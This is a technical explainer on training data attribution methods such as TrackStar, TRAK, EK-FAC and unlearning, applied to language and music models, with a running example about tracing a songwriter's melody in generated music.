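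Their finding seems to contradict earlier work, in which memorized examples had unusually sharp curvature. The difference comes from averaging across examples. Suppose one example in a million has a curvature of 1,000 in a direction that no other example uses. The average curvature in that direction is only 0.001, while a mechanism that every example uses with a curvature of 1 has an average of 1.

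Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, from about 20 million tokens. They used K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without its final correction. At one layer, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, and the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text.

They then removed the flattest parts of the weights in three layers and prompted the model with the openings of passages it had memorized. They compared this with two other methods. One used singular value decomposition (SVD), which needs no data, to remove parts according to their size in the weight matrix. The other trained a mask to suppress known memorized passages.

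| Version of the model | Training passages recited | Historical quotes recited | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.0 |
| Flattest parts removed | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.8 |
| Smallest parts removed (SVD) | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.5 |
| Trained mask | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.6 |

The mask did much worse on the historical quotes, which it had not been trained on. SVD did about as well as curvature, so this experiment is weak evidence that curvature in particular is needed. In a smaller model with 1 billion parameters, the curvature method had a clearer advantage, leaving 27.7% of the quotes compared with 39.6% for SVD.

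The edit affected other abilities to very different degrees. The edited 7B model kept 95–106% of its original scores on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions that came with a source text. It kept 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory and 66–74% on mathematics. Accuracy fell most on rare types of fact. It fell by 78% on the names of company chief executives but barely changed on countries' largest cities.

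The mathematics results show why low curvature doesn't prove that something is distinctive. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Addition is a common building block, but the model may do it with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that they can only speculate about why some skills depend on low-curvature directions.

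The separation is also less reliable when an example mixes ordinary and unusual content. Bernstein and colleagues trained an image classifier on 50,000 photographs and 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept only about 45 of the most curved directions in the first layer, the classifier still recognised the photographs almost as well as before but gave fewer than 30% of the noise images their assigned labels. In the last layer, no cut-off separated the photographs from the noise images.

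The researchers then tried real photographs with wrong labels. In the first layer, mislabelled and correctly labelled photographs contributed to curved and flat directions in the same proportion. Across the whole network, the wrong labels were separated into the flat directions only when they computed the curvature from correctly labelled photographs alone. A song is probably more like a mislabelled photograph than noise, because most of it is standard.

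Even a clean separation wouldn't identify the source of an output, since these experiments edit a model and don't rank its training examples. Curvature also doesn't always work for single examples. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) measured how the loss of image generators curves as the input changes. This showed when a model had begun to memorize, but not how often it would copy a particular image.

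### TrackStar and what each correction adds

TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, combines all of these corrections. Its score is the cosine of G(z) and G(q), where

G(z) = R^(−1/2) P (∇L(z) / √V)

V holds the second moments from training. P is a random projection that compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers. R approximates the Hessian from the compressed gradients. Applying R's inverse square root to both the query gradient and the passage gradient is equivalent to putting R's full inverse between them, and it lets the analyst store one vector per passage and reuse it for every query.

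The new part is the choice of R. Chang and colleagues computed one matrix from the training passages and another from the queries, then mixed them:

R = λR_query + (1 − λ)R_train

If a question template is rare in the training data, using the training matrix alone would make it look distinctive. But the template occurs in every query, so it has a large value in the query matrix. Suppose the template's direction has a value of 1 in the training matrix and 100 in the query matrix, while the direction for a particular fact has a value of 1 in both. With λ = 0.9, the mixed values are 90.1 and 1, so the template loses nearly all its weight.

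Chang and colleagues set λ so that about 1,000 of the 65,536 directions lost weight. λ was 0.90 for a search of Wikipedia sentences and 0.99 for web pages, which have larger gradients because they are longer. The default in an open-source version is also 1,000 directions, according to its documentation, Bergson's *Trackstar*.

The analyst's choice of queries therefore affects what counts as common. If the query matrix came from fifty generated versions of the songwriter's melody, the correction would reduce the melody's weight as though it were a template. A varied sample of the model's output would be safer.

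The table lists what each correction added in the search of 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. The last column shows how much one extra training step changed the probability of the right answer.

| Corrections | Mean reciprocal rank | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.064 | +0.35% |
| Unit normalization | 0.266 | +0.65% |
| Normalization and Hessian | 0.290 | +0.85% |
| Normalization and second moments | 0.300 | +0.71% |
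| All three | 0.295 | +0.87% |
| All three, with the mixed Hessian (TrackStar) | 0.365 | +0.90% |

Unit normalization helped most. The ordinary Hessian improved the change in probability but did little to help find sentences that state the fact, and adding second moments to it made almost no difference. The mixed Hessian then produced the second-largest gain in rank, which suggests that what the queries shared was a bigger obstacle than what the training sentences shared.

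TRAK, an earlier method with a Hessian correction but no unit normalization, did far worse. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.401 when picking out the right sentences from 300 distractors per fact, and 0.001 when searching all 19.6 million. Some decline is unavoidable, because a method that ranks the right sentence above 99% of the others puts it about fourth among 300 candidates but around 196,000th among 19.6 million.

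The decline was much worse because TRAK takes gradients of the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), instead of the loss. This multiplies the gradient of a token with probability p by 1 / (1 − p), so a token with a probability of 0.999 counts 1,000 times as much as it would under the loss, and one with a probability of 0.5 only twice as much. TRAK corrects for this with a single average for the whole example, so the most predictable tokens still dominate the score. When Chang and colleagues applied the correction to each token separately, the mean reciprocal rank rose from 0.001 to 0.122.

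### Passages that state a fact and passages that move the model

Chang and colleagues also searched all 365 million passages of C4, the web text they had trained their 8-billion-parameter model on. The stored gradients took up 87 terabytes. Another language model judged whether each retrieved passage stated the fact. In a manual check, its judgements had a false positive rate of 13% and a false negative rate of 11%.

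| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a stating passage in the top ten | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Text embeddings (Gecko) | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Dot product with second moments | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Cosine with second moments | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 was about twice as good as TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar's passages moved the model about two and a half times as much. The first result is unsurprising, because a passage that states a fact normally contains both names in the fact, and word search is good at finding names. The second is partly due to the test, which favours gradient methods because one training step at the end of training has an effect close to what a gradient score predicts. Still, the dot product did very badly on the same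 test because it doesn't correct for gradient lengths.

Many of the passages TrackStar retrieved probably worked by making an answer more likely in general. For example, a model asked for a person's native language can guess "English" without knowing anything about that person. 62% of the retrieved passages at least partly matched the name of the answer. For the statement that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor who writes about Ethiopia. That passage could teach the model to link the name Alemayehu with Ethiopia.

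Some results were noise. The top passage for a query about Detroit as the birthplace of Cadillac advertised a podcast about comics and films. Long, repetitive pages also still ranked high for some queries, despite normalization.

The results depended on how often C4 mentioned both names in a fact. For facts with 100 to 1,000 such passages, nearly 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact and another 40% matched at least part of a name. Partial matches were more common for rarer facts. For facts with more than 10,000 passages, both kinds of match were less common. Some of those queries were faulty, such as one about which country "City" is in. Chang and colleagues also suggest that the model learned very common facts early, so their gradients were small by the end of training. A melody that a model has learned perfectly could be hard to trace for the same reason.

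Tracks in a similar style could therefore score higher than the songwriter's own track, because they make many similar tunes more likely. TrackStar's ranking did improve with larger models and longer training, which suggests that better models rely more on passages that state the fact.

### Isolating one feature of the query

Sindlinger and colleagues tested these corrections by retraining small language models without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the queries that the full model got right and the retrained model got wrong, then checked whether gradient scores found the relevant sentences. All their methods used unit normalization. K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns, a version of TrackStar did best on facts, and scores without a Hessian were consistently the weakest.

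Success varied widely. In the largest model trained on Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed texts, up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the right pattern for phrases such as "there are few cars", but at most 35% contained both names in a fact. Unit normalization also had the side effect of ranking short fragments highly. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 22% of the top sentences for facts were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." A fragment this short contains little besides the name, so the name almost entirely determines the direction of its gradient. In music, cutting all tracks into segments of equal length should reduce this problem.

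Sindlinger and colleagues mainly ranked sentences by a contrast between two nearly identical queries:

ΔI(z) = I(z, q⁺) − I(z, q⁻)

For example, q⁺ could be "The boy hurt himself" and q⁻ "The boy hurt herself". Subtraction cancels most of what the two sentences share. For facts and two of the grammatical patterns, ranking by q⁺ alone gave fairly similar results. For the other two patterns, which included "himself" and "herself", the contrast was essential.

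An analyst could do the same with the generated song by changing its melody and keeping the loop. In the two-direction example, removing the melody changes the query from (10, 1) to (10, 0). This changes the dot product by 0 for the common track and by 1 for the rare match, so ranking tracks by the difference puts the rare match first, even with the simplest score. A real replacement melody would have its own gradient, so averaging over several replacements would be sensible. A broader version subtracts each track's average score over many unrelated outputs.

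## Splitting scores into shared and output-specific influence in music models

A track's average score over many unrelated outputs estimates its global influence, the part of its scores that is the same for almost every output. If a company paid rights holders by raw score, tracks with high global influence would earn money no matter what the model generated. Han and colleagues therefore split each score into a global part, a part shared by a group of outputs, and a part specific to one output.

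### Three parts of one score

Raw scores for different outputs can be on very different scales, so Han and colleagues standardize them first. For each output t, they subtract the mean of its scores over all training segments and divide by the standard deviation:

z(i, t) = (τ(i, t) − μ(t)) / σ(t)

Here τ(i, t) is the raw score of training segment i for output t. They then write each standardized score as a sum:

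z(i, t) = global(i) + group(i, c) + specific(i, t)

- global(i) is the average of z(i, t) over all the outputs.
- group(i, c) is the average of z(i, t) − global(i) over the outputs in group c, the group that contains t.
- specific(i, t) is whatever remains.

K-means clustering groups outputs whose lists of scores are similar after the global part is subtracted. It does not use genre or sound.

Suppose a segment has standardized scores of 5, 3, 1 and −1 on four outputs, with the first two outputs in one group and the last two in another.

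| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 5 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Global part | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Group part | +2 | +2 | −2 | −2 |
| Specific part | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The segment's score is much higher for output 1 than for output 3, but the output-specific part of the score is +1 for both, because that part compares each output only with others in its group.

To measure how large each part is overall, Han and colleagues add up its squared values and divide by the sum of the squared scores. In this row, the squared scores add up to 36. The global and group parts contribute 16 each and the specific part contributes 4, so the global share is 16/36, or 44%. In the study, the sums run over every segment and every output.

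### What the scores of four music models contain

Han and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes each of MusicGen and InspireMusic, which both generate audio token by token. The training set was 30,000 ten-second segments from 10,000 tracks in MTG-Jamendo, a collection of Creative Commons recordings. Each model generated 480 outputs, from eight prompts in each of 12 genres with five random seeds per prompt. The researchers scored every segment for every output with six attribution methods and three variants of TRAK. One of the six, FactGraSS, resembles LoGra but compresses the gradients differently.

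The table gives the range of shares across the four models.

| Method | Global share | Group share |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| GradDot | 0.106–0.403 | 0.113–0.212 |
| GradCos | 0.106–0.401 | 0.113–0.209 |
| TracIn | 0.135–0.651 | 0.128–0.239 |
| LoGra | 0.059–0.134 | 0.070–0.101 |
| FactGraSS | 0.054–0.115 | 0.055–0.089 |
| TRAK and its variants | 0.014–0.043 | 0.028–0.052 |

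The worst case was TracIn on the larger InspireMusic model, where only about 18% of the variation in scores was specific to individual outputs. TRAK's specific share was above 90% in every model, but this doesn't prove that TRAK is accurate. The specific part is what is left after removing the shared part, so it also includes errors, and purely random scores would have a specific share of 98%.

Han and colleagues used deletion tests to check whether the parts correspond to real effects. They removed the 3,000 segments (a tenth of the training data) that scored highest on one part, and compared the effect with that of a random removal. They did this for GradDot and TRAK, with one global set, 12 group sets and 12 sets for individual prompts. The table shows the TRAK results in thousandths of a unit of log-likelihood per token.

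| Model | Global set | Group sets | Specific sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen, small | −3.42 | −3.13 | −7.23 |
| MusicGen, large | −2.42 | −2.48 | −3.21 |
| InspireMusic, base | −16.79 | −10.48 | −23.12 |
| InspireMusic, 1.5B | −18.84 | −9.98 | −11.80 |

The first column gives the drop across all outputs. The second gives how much further the targeted group dropped than the other groups, and the third gives how much further the targeted prompt's outputs dropped than others in their group. Every figure is negative, as expected if each part has an effect within its own scope. GradDot's figures were also negative, but smaller in magnitude in all 12 comparisons. The effects are small per token, but 7.23 thousandths adds up to about 14 over the 2,000 tokens of a ten-second MusicGen clip.

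These results support the scores of large sets of segments. Three thousand segments contain about as much music as 1,000 of the supplied tracks, so the tests can't show that the top-ranked song for an output was its main source.

Han and colleagues also challenge the usual explanation of global influence, that some training examples have very long gradients. They compared each segment's global score with the length of its gradient and with how closely the gradient's direction matched that of the average output gradient. The rank correlation with length was at most 0.18 in magnitude, except for TracIn, where it reached 0.32. The correlation with direction ranged from 0.29 to 1.00.

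The way GradDot and GradCos compute their scores almost guarantees a high correlation with direction. A low correlation with length is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a long gradient can make a score very negative as well as very positive. The shares are more convincing, since GradCos ignores gradient length and yet its global share is almost the same as GradDot's in all four models. Normalization therefore removed almost no global influence here, though it helped a great deal in searches of web text. This may be because the music segments were all ten seconds long, whereas web pages vary widely in length.

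Han and colleagues don't know what the groups represent. Two outputs in the same group shared a genre at most 20% of the time, compared with 8% for random grouping. Grouping the outputs by simple audio features gave matches of at most 28%. These figures are above chance but low.

The choice of grouping also changes the specific scores. When the researchers grouped outputs by genre instead of by score, about half of the 50 segments with the highest specific scores changed for GradDot, GradCos and TracIn. For the other methods, 20–36% changed. An analyst who reports a specific score should therefore say how they formed the groups and check whether the top tracks stay the same under a different grouping.

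### Specific to an output, common in the corpus

A high specific score means a track matters more for this output than for the other outputs in the sample. The score does not measure how many other tracks in the corpus contain the same material.

Suppose one of the 480 outputs contains the songwriter's loop and another contains her melody. In the catalogue of a million tracks, 5,000 have the loop and three have the melody. Assume that sharing either element with an output adds 5 to a track's raw score for that output, and that scores otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 1. After standardization, the loop tracks score about 4.7 and the melody tracks 5.0. If each group has 40 outputs and these tracks score zero on all the others, the specific parts are 4.6 and 4.9. The decomposition would label both the loop and the melody as specific, although only the melody is rare.

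The opposite error is possible too. If the analyst's prompts all asked for songs like hers and half the outputs contained the melody, half of her track's score would move into the global part. That half would then look like general influence on the model, even though the melody came from a single source.

A corpus count can connect the two. The analyst takes the tracks with high specific scores, identifies the passage they share with the output, and counts that passage's independent sources in the whole corpus. Counting only among the top-ranked tracks would miss most of the 5,000 that contain the loop.

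Removing sources and retraining the model is the more direct test. If the model depends on the songwriter for the melody, removing her track and its covers will make the melody much less probable, whereas removing any one source of the loop will barely change the loop's probability. Removing the 3,000 highest-scoring segments, as Han and colleagues did, can't show this difference because it may delete many independent sources of a stock pattern.

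Scoring the melody separately from the chords also helps. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Computational Copyright* that for a model that generates one event at a time, a training piece's influence on the log-likelihood of a passage is the sum of its influences on the individual events. In a symbolic model, which generates notes as data instead of sound, the analyst could therefore add up the scores for the melody notes alone. This is much harder in MusicGen, whose tokens encode the mixed sound of all the instruments playing at a given moment.

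### Comparing scores with retraining

Symbolic models are small enough to retrain many times. Deng and colleagues trained one on 5,000 excerpts from piano performances and fine-tuned another on 28,000 pop song transcriptions. They retrained both without random subsets of the data. The rank correlations between attribution scores and retraining results were 0.30 and 0.37 for TRAK and 0.35 and 0.41 for LoGra.

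Han and colleagues cite this study for the mismatch between similarity and influence. On the pop model, embeddings from two audio encoders, MERT and CLAP, had correlations of 0.016 and 0.014 with retraining, and a measure of melodic similarity reached 0.068. The researchers also removed pieces with high influence scores but low similarity to a generated sample. The retrained model assigned the sample a lower likelihood than after a random removal, so these pieces did contribute to it.

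The two measures agree on the most influential pieces, but mainly in the sense of pieces that influence the model's output in general, because the main comparison by Deng and colleagues ranked pieces by their average score over all generated samples. This average is close to what Han and colleagues call the global part. A smaller listening study ranked pieces separately for each of 20 samples and found a similar pattern.

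Retraining is too expensive for most audio models. Han, Panahi and Tatar (2026), in *ARIA*, propose four checks that need only the table of scores, and all four look for methods that ignore the query:

- κ is the average correlation, ignoring its sign, between the score lists of two outputs.
- r₁ is the share of the squared scores explained by a single list of training scores, scaled up or down for each output.
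- r₂:₅ is the share explained by the next four such lists.
- p is the share that comes from giving every segment the same score.

If κ is near 1, or if r₁ is near 1 and scaling is similar across outputs, almost every output gets the same ranking. The researchers tried the checks on a symbolic piano model that already had retraining results.

| Method | Correlation with retraining | κ | r₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
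| TRAK | 0.318 | 0.022 | 0.047 |
| TracIn | 0.149 | 0.106 | 0.102 |
| GradCos | 0.112 | 0.123 | 0.137 |
| GradDot | 0.089 | 0.129 | 0.147 |

κ and r₁ ranked the four methods in the same order as retraining did. In the paper's own figures, r₂:₅ swaps the last two methods and p puts GradDot second, although the paper states that all four checks match retraining's order. Four methods can be ordered in only 24 ways, so a random ordering would match retraining's about 4% of the time.

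The checks can expose a bad method, but passing them doesn't show that a method is good, because random scores would pass easily. A κ of 0.129 is not close to the value a fixed ranking would give, although Han, Panahi and Tatar describe the rankings of TracIn and GradDot as largely independent of the query.

### Melody, harmony, rhythm and timbre

ARIA's other component takes the tracks that score highest for an output and measures how alike they are in each musical aspect, compared with random groups of the same size. For symbolic music, the aspects are melody, harmony, rhythm, dynamics and texture. For audio, they are rhythm, harmony and timbre (the character of the sound). The audio list omits melody because software can't yet extract it reliably from full recordings.

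Han, Panahi and Tatar applied this to an audio model trained on 67,219 tracks, scoring its three stages separately. The semantic stage plans the general musical content, and the coarse and fine stages fill in the sound. The table shows some of the results for the top 300 tracks. The last three columns are in standard deviations of the random groups, and a positive number means the top tracks are more alike than random ones.

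| Method and stage | κ | r₁ | Rhythm | Harmony | Timbre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactGraSS, semantic | 0.012 | 0.006 | +1.08 | −0.83 | +2.47 |
| LoGra, semantic | 0.013 | 0.008 | +0.96 | −1.53 | +1.41 |
| TRAK, semantic | 0.076 | 0.282 | +1.51 | −3.63 | −0.86 |
| TRAK, fine | 0.641 | 0.772 | +0.45 | +1.25 | +0.73 |
| TRAK, coarse | 0.991 | 0.993 | −2.78 | −5.89 | −7.58 |
| GradCos, coarse | 0.997 | 1.000 | −2.81 | +8.56 | +29.56 |

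At the coarse stage, GradCos returned nearly the same tracks for every output. Those tracks happened to sound alike, so without the checks GradCos would look like an excellent detector of shared timbre. When the researchers subtracted the dominant list of scores, the timbre result fell from +29.56 to −7.57 and the harmony result from +8.56 to −3.84.

A method can also pass the checks at one stage and fail them at another. TRAK had a low κ at the semantic stage but gave almost the same ranking for every output at the coarse stage. An analyst therefore has to run the checks on the model and stage they are using, and can't rely on TRAK's good results elsewhere.

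The aspect results are fragile. TRAK's harmony result at the fine stage was −5.70 without the small constant that stabilises its matrix inverse, and +1.25 with a constant of 0.01. The paper also applies no fixed cut-off for the checks. It treats TRAK at the fine stage (r₁ of 0.772) as usable but dismisses FactGraSS at the same stage (r₁ of 0.866).

ARIA would help little with the songwriter's melody even if it could measure melody in audio. It compares the top tracks with one another, not with the output. The 300 tracks form 44,850 pairs, and only three of those pairs are between her track and its two covers or between the covers themselves. A high result would more likely come from something that many of the 300 tracks share, such as a style or a standard progression.

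### Unlearning the generated song

In *Large-Scale Training Data Attribution for Music Generative Models via Unlearning*, Choi, Koo and colleagues at Sony AI (2025) try a method that doesn't need a gradient for every training track. They make the model unlearn the generated song once, then measure how much the loss rises on each training track. The tracks with the largest rises get the highest scores. This reverses the direct test, which would make the model unlearn each training track in turn and measure how much worse it predicts the generated song.

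The unlearning step changes the parameters from θ₀ to

θ = θ₀ + (1/N) F⁻¹ ∇L(q)

where N is the number of training tracks, q is the generated song, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which here stands in for the Hessian. Moving along the gradient raises the loss on the song. For a small step, the loss on track z rises by about

(1/N) ∇L(z)ᵀ F⁻¹ ∇L(q)

This is the influence function. Unlearning therefore computes a similar quantity in a different way, and it has the same difficulty with stock material. Choi and colleagues also keep only the diagonal of F, so the correction can't account for parameters that vary together.

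They tested the method on a diffusion model, which generates music by gradually removing noise. The model was trained on 115,000 tracks. For each of 40 of those tracks, they made the model unlearn the track and checked whether its loss rose more than any other track's. With the best settings, it always did. This is an easy test, because the method had just raised the loss on that track.

The model pads short tracks with silence to two minutes, so unlearning a short track with its padding mostly made the model unlearn silence. The average rank of the right track was 6,616. Ignoring the padding throughout improved the average rank to 1, but some very short tracks kept appearing among the top results for different targets. The researchers finally ignored the padding during unlearning and included it when measuring the loss.

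Choi and colleagues then scored all the training tracks for 16 generated songs. Influence was concentrated in a few tracks per song, and the scores had a correlation of 0.46 with CLAP similarity. They didn't retrain the model without the top tracks, so the experiment doesn't show whether those tracks mattered. Complete Music Update (2026) described a "fairly big" gap between a Nikkei headline about the method and what the paper demonstrates.

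The method is also slow. Unlearning a song takes about 20 minutes on one H100 processor, and computing the losses takes about five hours on eight of them. At that rate, scoring 480 outputs to estimate global influence would take more than 19,000 processor-hours.

A later test on images gives more reason for doubt. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods on 20 generated images. For each image, they removed the 2% of training images that a method ranked most influential, retrained the model, and generated the image again from the same random seed. A method's score is how often the image changed more than it did after a random removal, so 0.5 means no difference. On three image collections, the method that Choi and colleagues had adapted scored between 0.51 and 0.55,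 while the best influence function method scored between 0.72 and 0.79.

Serrà and colleagues, also at Sony AI, propose a version that scored between 0.76 and 0.90. It keeps training on real data while it unlearns the output, and it measures each change in loss relative to the size of the loss. It also adds the same noise before and after unlearning. Without this step, its score on one collection fell by 19%. The top images for different outputs overlapped little more than random choices would, so global influence may be less of a problem for this method. None of these results are for music, so the improved version still needs the same test there.

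### Tests with known sources

Researchers can also check a music attribution method by planting a source in the training data. In *TRUEMUSE*, Yu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned text-to-music models on a few clips at a time and linked each set to a rare word in the prompt. In 50 cases the source was one clip with a particular melody, and they prompted for that melody in new arrangements, such as rock or string quartet. In eight cases the clips came from six musicians in one genre, to test whether a method would wrongly credit a shared style to one artist.

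These two settings are close to the songwriter's melody and loop. Yu and Liu tested only methods based on embedding similarity and found them unreliable. Applying gradient scores and unlearning to the same models would show whether those methods are more reliable. This test would first require checking the outputs, because a model fine-tuned on a melody doesn't always reproduce it, and a clip can be in the training data without having shaped the output.

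Some developers avoid the problem by logging the user's inputs. MixAudio, a generator from Neutune, accepts only audio as input and logs which recording it used for each instrumental part. In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues at Neutune argue that shared rhythm or harmony can't prove that a track was used. They replaced one input at a time and found that the output's timbre followed one input and its harmony followed another.

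Their tests also show why a shared part matters for similarity scores. On tracks that MixAudio hadn't trained on, a rival system's outputs were slightly closer in style to their own prompts than MixAudio's were (0.534 against 0.516). But the rival's outputs had a similarity of 0.123 to unrelated prompts, while MixAudio's had none. Subtracting this baseline puts MixAudio ahead, by 0.516 to 0.411.

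An input log doesn't show what the model learned in training, so Kim and colleagues also searched the training data for matches to the outputs. Listeners then sorted the matches into categories, including "commonplace" for material too ordinary to count as a reproduction.

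## Controlled tests of repetition, look-alike text and format

Planting a source in the training data is easier with text than with music, because researchers can invent a fact, write any number of documents about it, and check that the model learned it. Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark this way to find out which properties of a corpus make attribution fail.

### Repeated facts and look-alike documents

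They taught invented facts to Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters. In the main task, each fact was about a made-up function that always returns the same value. The names of the functions and values were new to the model, so it could learn which value went with which function only from the planted documents. Another language model wrote these documents in seven genres, including tutorials and cheat sheets. The test queries had the form "The output of f2(67) is", and no document about these functions used that wording.

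Yu and colleagues trained separate models on 50 functions with 1, 5, 10, 30 or 50 documents each. They then repeated the experiment with an equal number of look-alikes added. Each look-alike was a single line that had the wording of a query and the right value but was about a different function.

The table shows recall, which here is the share of a fact's N documents that a method ranked in its top N. A random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with look-alikes.

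| Method | 1 document per fact | 10 documents | 50 documents | 1 document, with look-alikes | 50 documents, with look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| GradDot | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| RepSim | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

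BM25 did well because each invented name is a rare word found only in the query and the documents about that function. RepSim, which compares the model's internal vectors, almost always ranked a query's look-alikes above the documents that stated the fact.

Fifty documents about one function are like fifty covers of the songwriter's tune, and a look-alike is like a song with the same arrangement but a different tune. Repetition is a problem partly because duplicates split the influence among them.

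However, repetition alone doesn't explain TRAK's decline. The standard version compresses each gradient to 4,000 numbers, and its recall fell from 0.88 to 0.07. When Yu and colleagues kept 126,976 numbers, recall fell only from 0.97 to 0.51. They also kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so a model with one document per fact was trained on each document 200 times, compared with only four times for a model with 50 documents per fact.

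The look-alikes' high scores may also be partly justified. Each look-alike ends in the right value, so training on it could make that value more likely, but the benchmark counts only documents that state the fact as correct. Models trained with look-alikes answered 78–99% of queries correctly, while models trained without them, on at least five documents per fact, answered 100% correctly. The look-alikes therefore didn't help as a group, but a single look-alike could still have made its own value more likely.

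In a second task, the model learned rules for sending objects to one of two queues, such as sending a suitcase to Birch if it has a red strap and to Cedar otherwise. The queries used new nouns and new combinations of properties. No gradient method had a recall above 0.32, while BM25 had a recall of 1.00 because each rule had its own property words.

### Why whole-document scores fail

Gradient methods normally average the contributions of all the tokens in a document. The documents about functions had about 250 tokens each, and only a few of those tokens connected the function to its value.

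Suppose five tokens in the right document score 30 each, and every other token's score is random noise with a standard deviation of 5. The right document averages about 0.6 per token and an unrelated one averages about zero, but noise would put roughly 9% of unrelated documents above the right one, or more than 200 in a corpus of 2,500. If the analyst averages only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document, the right document scores about 21 and unrelated ones about 11, with almost no overlap.

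Averaging token scores also favours short documents. The look-alikes had about 12 tokens each, nearly all of which matched the query. When Yu and colleagues summed the scores instead, EK-FAC's recall with look-alikes rose from 0.06 to 0.44, so document length caused much of its earlier failure with them.

TRAK has an additional problem because it multiplies each document's score by a weight, which is one minus the average probability of the document's tokens. The models had memorized the real documents, so those documents had weights below 0.01. The look-alikes had weights of 0.17–0.20, roughly 20 times as high, which was enough to put a look-alike first for every query.

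### The factor 1 − p

The usual training loss, called cross-entropy, has a similar effect on individual tokens. If p is the probability the model gives to the right token, cross-entropy is −log p. The alternative that Yu and colleagues tried is the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)). The derivatives with respect to p are:

- cross-entropy: −1/p
- negative log-odds: −1/p − 1/(1 − p) = −1/(p(1 − p))

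The first is (1 − p) times the second. By the chain rule, multiplying each derivative by the gradient of p gives the gradient of that loss, so

∇(cross-entropy) = (1 − p) × ∇(negative log-odds)

The cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. Cross-entropy shrinks the gradient most for the tokens the model predicts best, which probably include the token that states the answer once the model has learned a fact well. The log-odds gradient, measured at the model's raw output scores, always has a length between 1 and √2, even as the token's predicted probability p approaches 1.

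For one query about a routing rule, object names scored highest under cross-entropy, and a document stating the rule ranked 1,499th of 1,500. Under negative log-odds, queue names scored highest and the same document ranked 12th.

The full repair uses negative log-odds and averages only the ten highest-scoring tokens. The table shows GradDot's recall on one model trained with look-alikes and 50 documents per function.

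| Loss | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The repair raised average recall across six methods by between 35 percentage points (TrackStar) and 72 (GradDot). After the repair, TrackStar's recall with look-alikes was still only 0.13, and the best method on the routing rules, EK-FAC, reached only 0.55.

These gains seem to contradict the Wikipedia search by Chang and colleagues, in which log-odds gradients were the main reason TRAK failed. The factor 1 − p explains both results. Log-odds gives more weight to the most predictable tokens. In ordinary text, many of these tokens, such as the end of a common phrase, carry little information, but in the benchmark they include the invented facts that the model has memorized.

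Cross-entropy gives less weight to both the songwriter's loop and a melody that the model has memorized. Negative log-odds doesn't reduce the weight of either, so an analyst who uses it to separate distinctive content from common building blocks needs some other correction for the common ones.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only single-token answers, while a melody has many tokens. They also point out that real cases have no known answer to guide the choice of how many tokens to keep. Their models were also unusual because fine-tuning had damaged other abilities. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the original model scored 49.5% and the three fine-tuned models they tested scored between 19.7% and 33.9%.

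### Removing the top-ranked documents and retraining

Yu and colleagues also tested the log-odds change on real facts, using the FTRACE-TREX benchmark. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built this benchmark in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* from sentences in encyclopedia abstracts, labeled with the facts they state. BM25 was better than gradient methods at finding those sentences. Akyürek and colleagues suggest saturation as one explanation. If the model can nearly predict a fact before training on the sentence, that training changes the prediction little.

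Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 300 million parameters on 1.56 million examples from this collection and chose 50 facts it had learned. For each method, they removed the 11,522 examples it ranked highest for these facts, retrained the model, and measured how far its accuracy on the facts fell. Control models trained on all the examples averaged 86% accuracy.

| Examples removed | Share of labelled sources removed | Fall in accuracy (points) |
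|---|---|---|
| TRAK, standard | 13% | 8 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 |
| EK-FAC, standard | 17% | 30 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 27% | 44 |
| GradDot, standard | 8% | 7 |
| GradDot, log-odds | 17% | 22 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 |
| All labelled sources | 100% | 9 |

Removing every labelled source barely hurt the model, so it could answer most of the questions from other material. Akyürek and colleagues had warned that the labels cover only literal statements. For example, they would miss a sentence that says Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, even though a model can infer from it that he was born in Hawaii.

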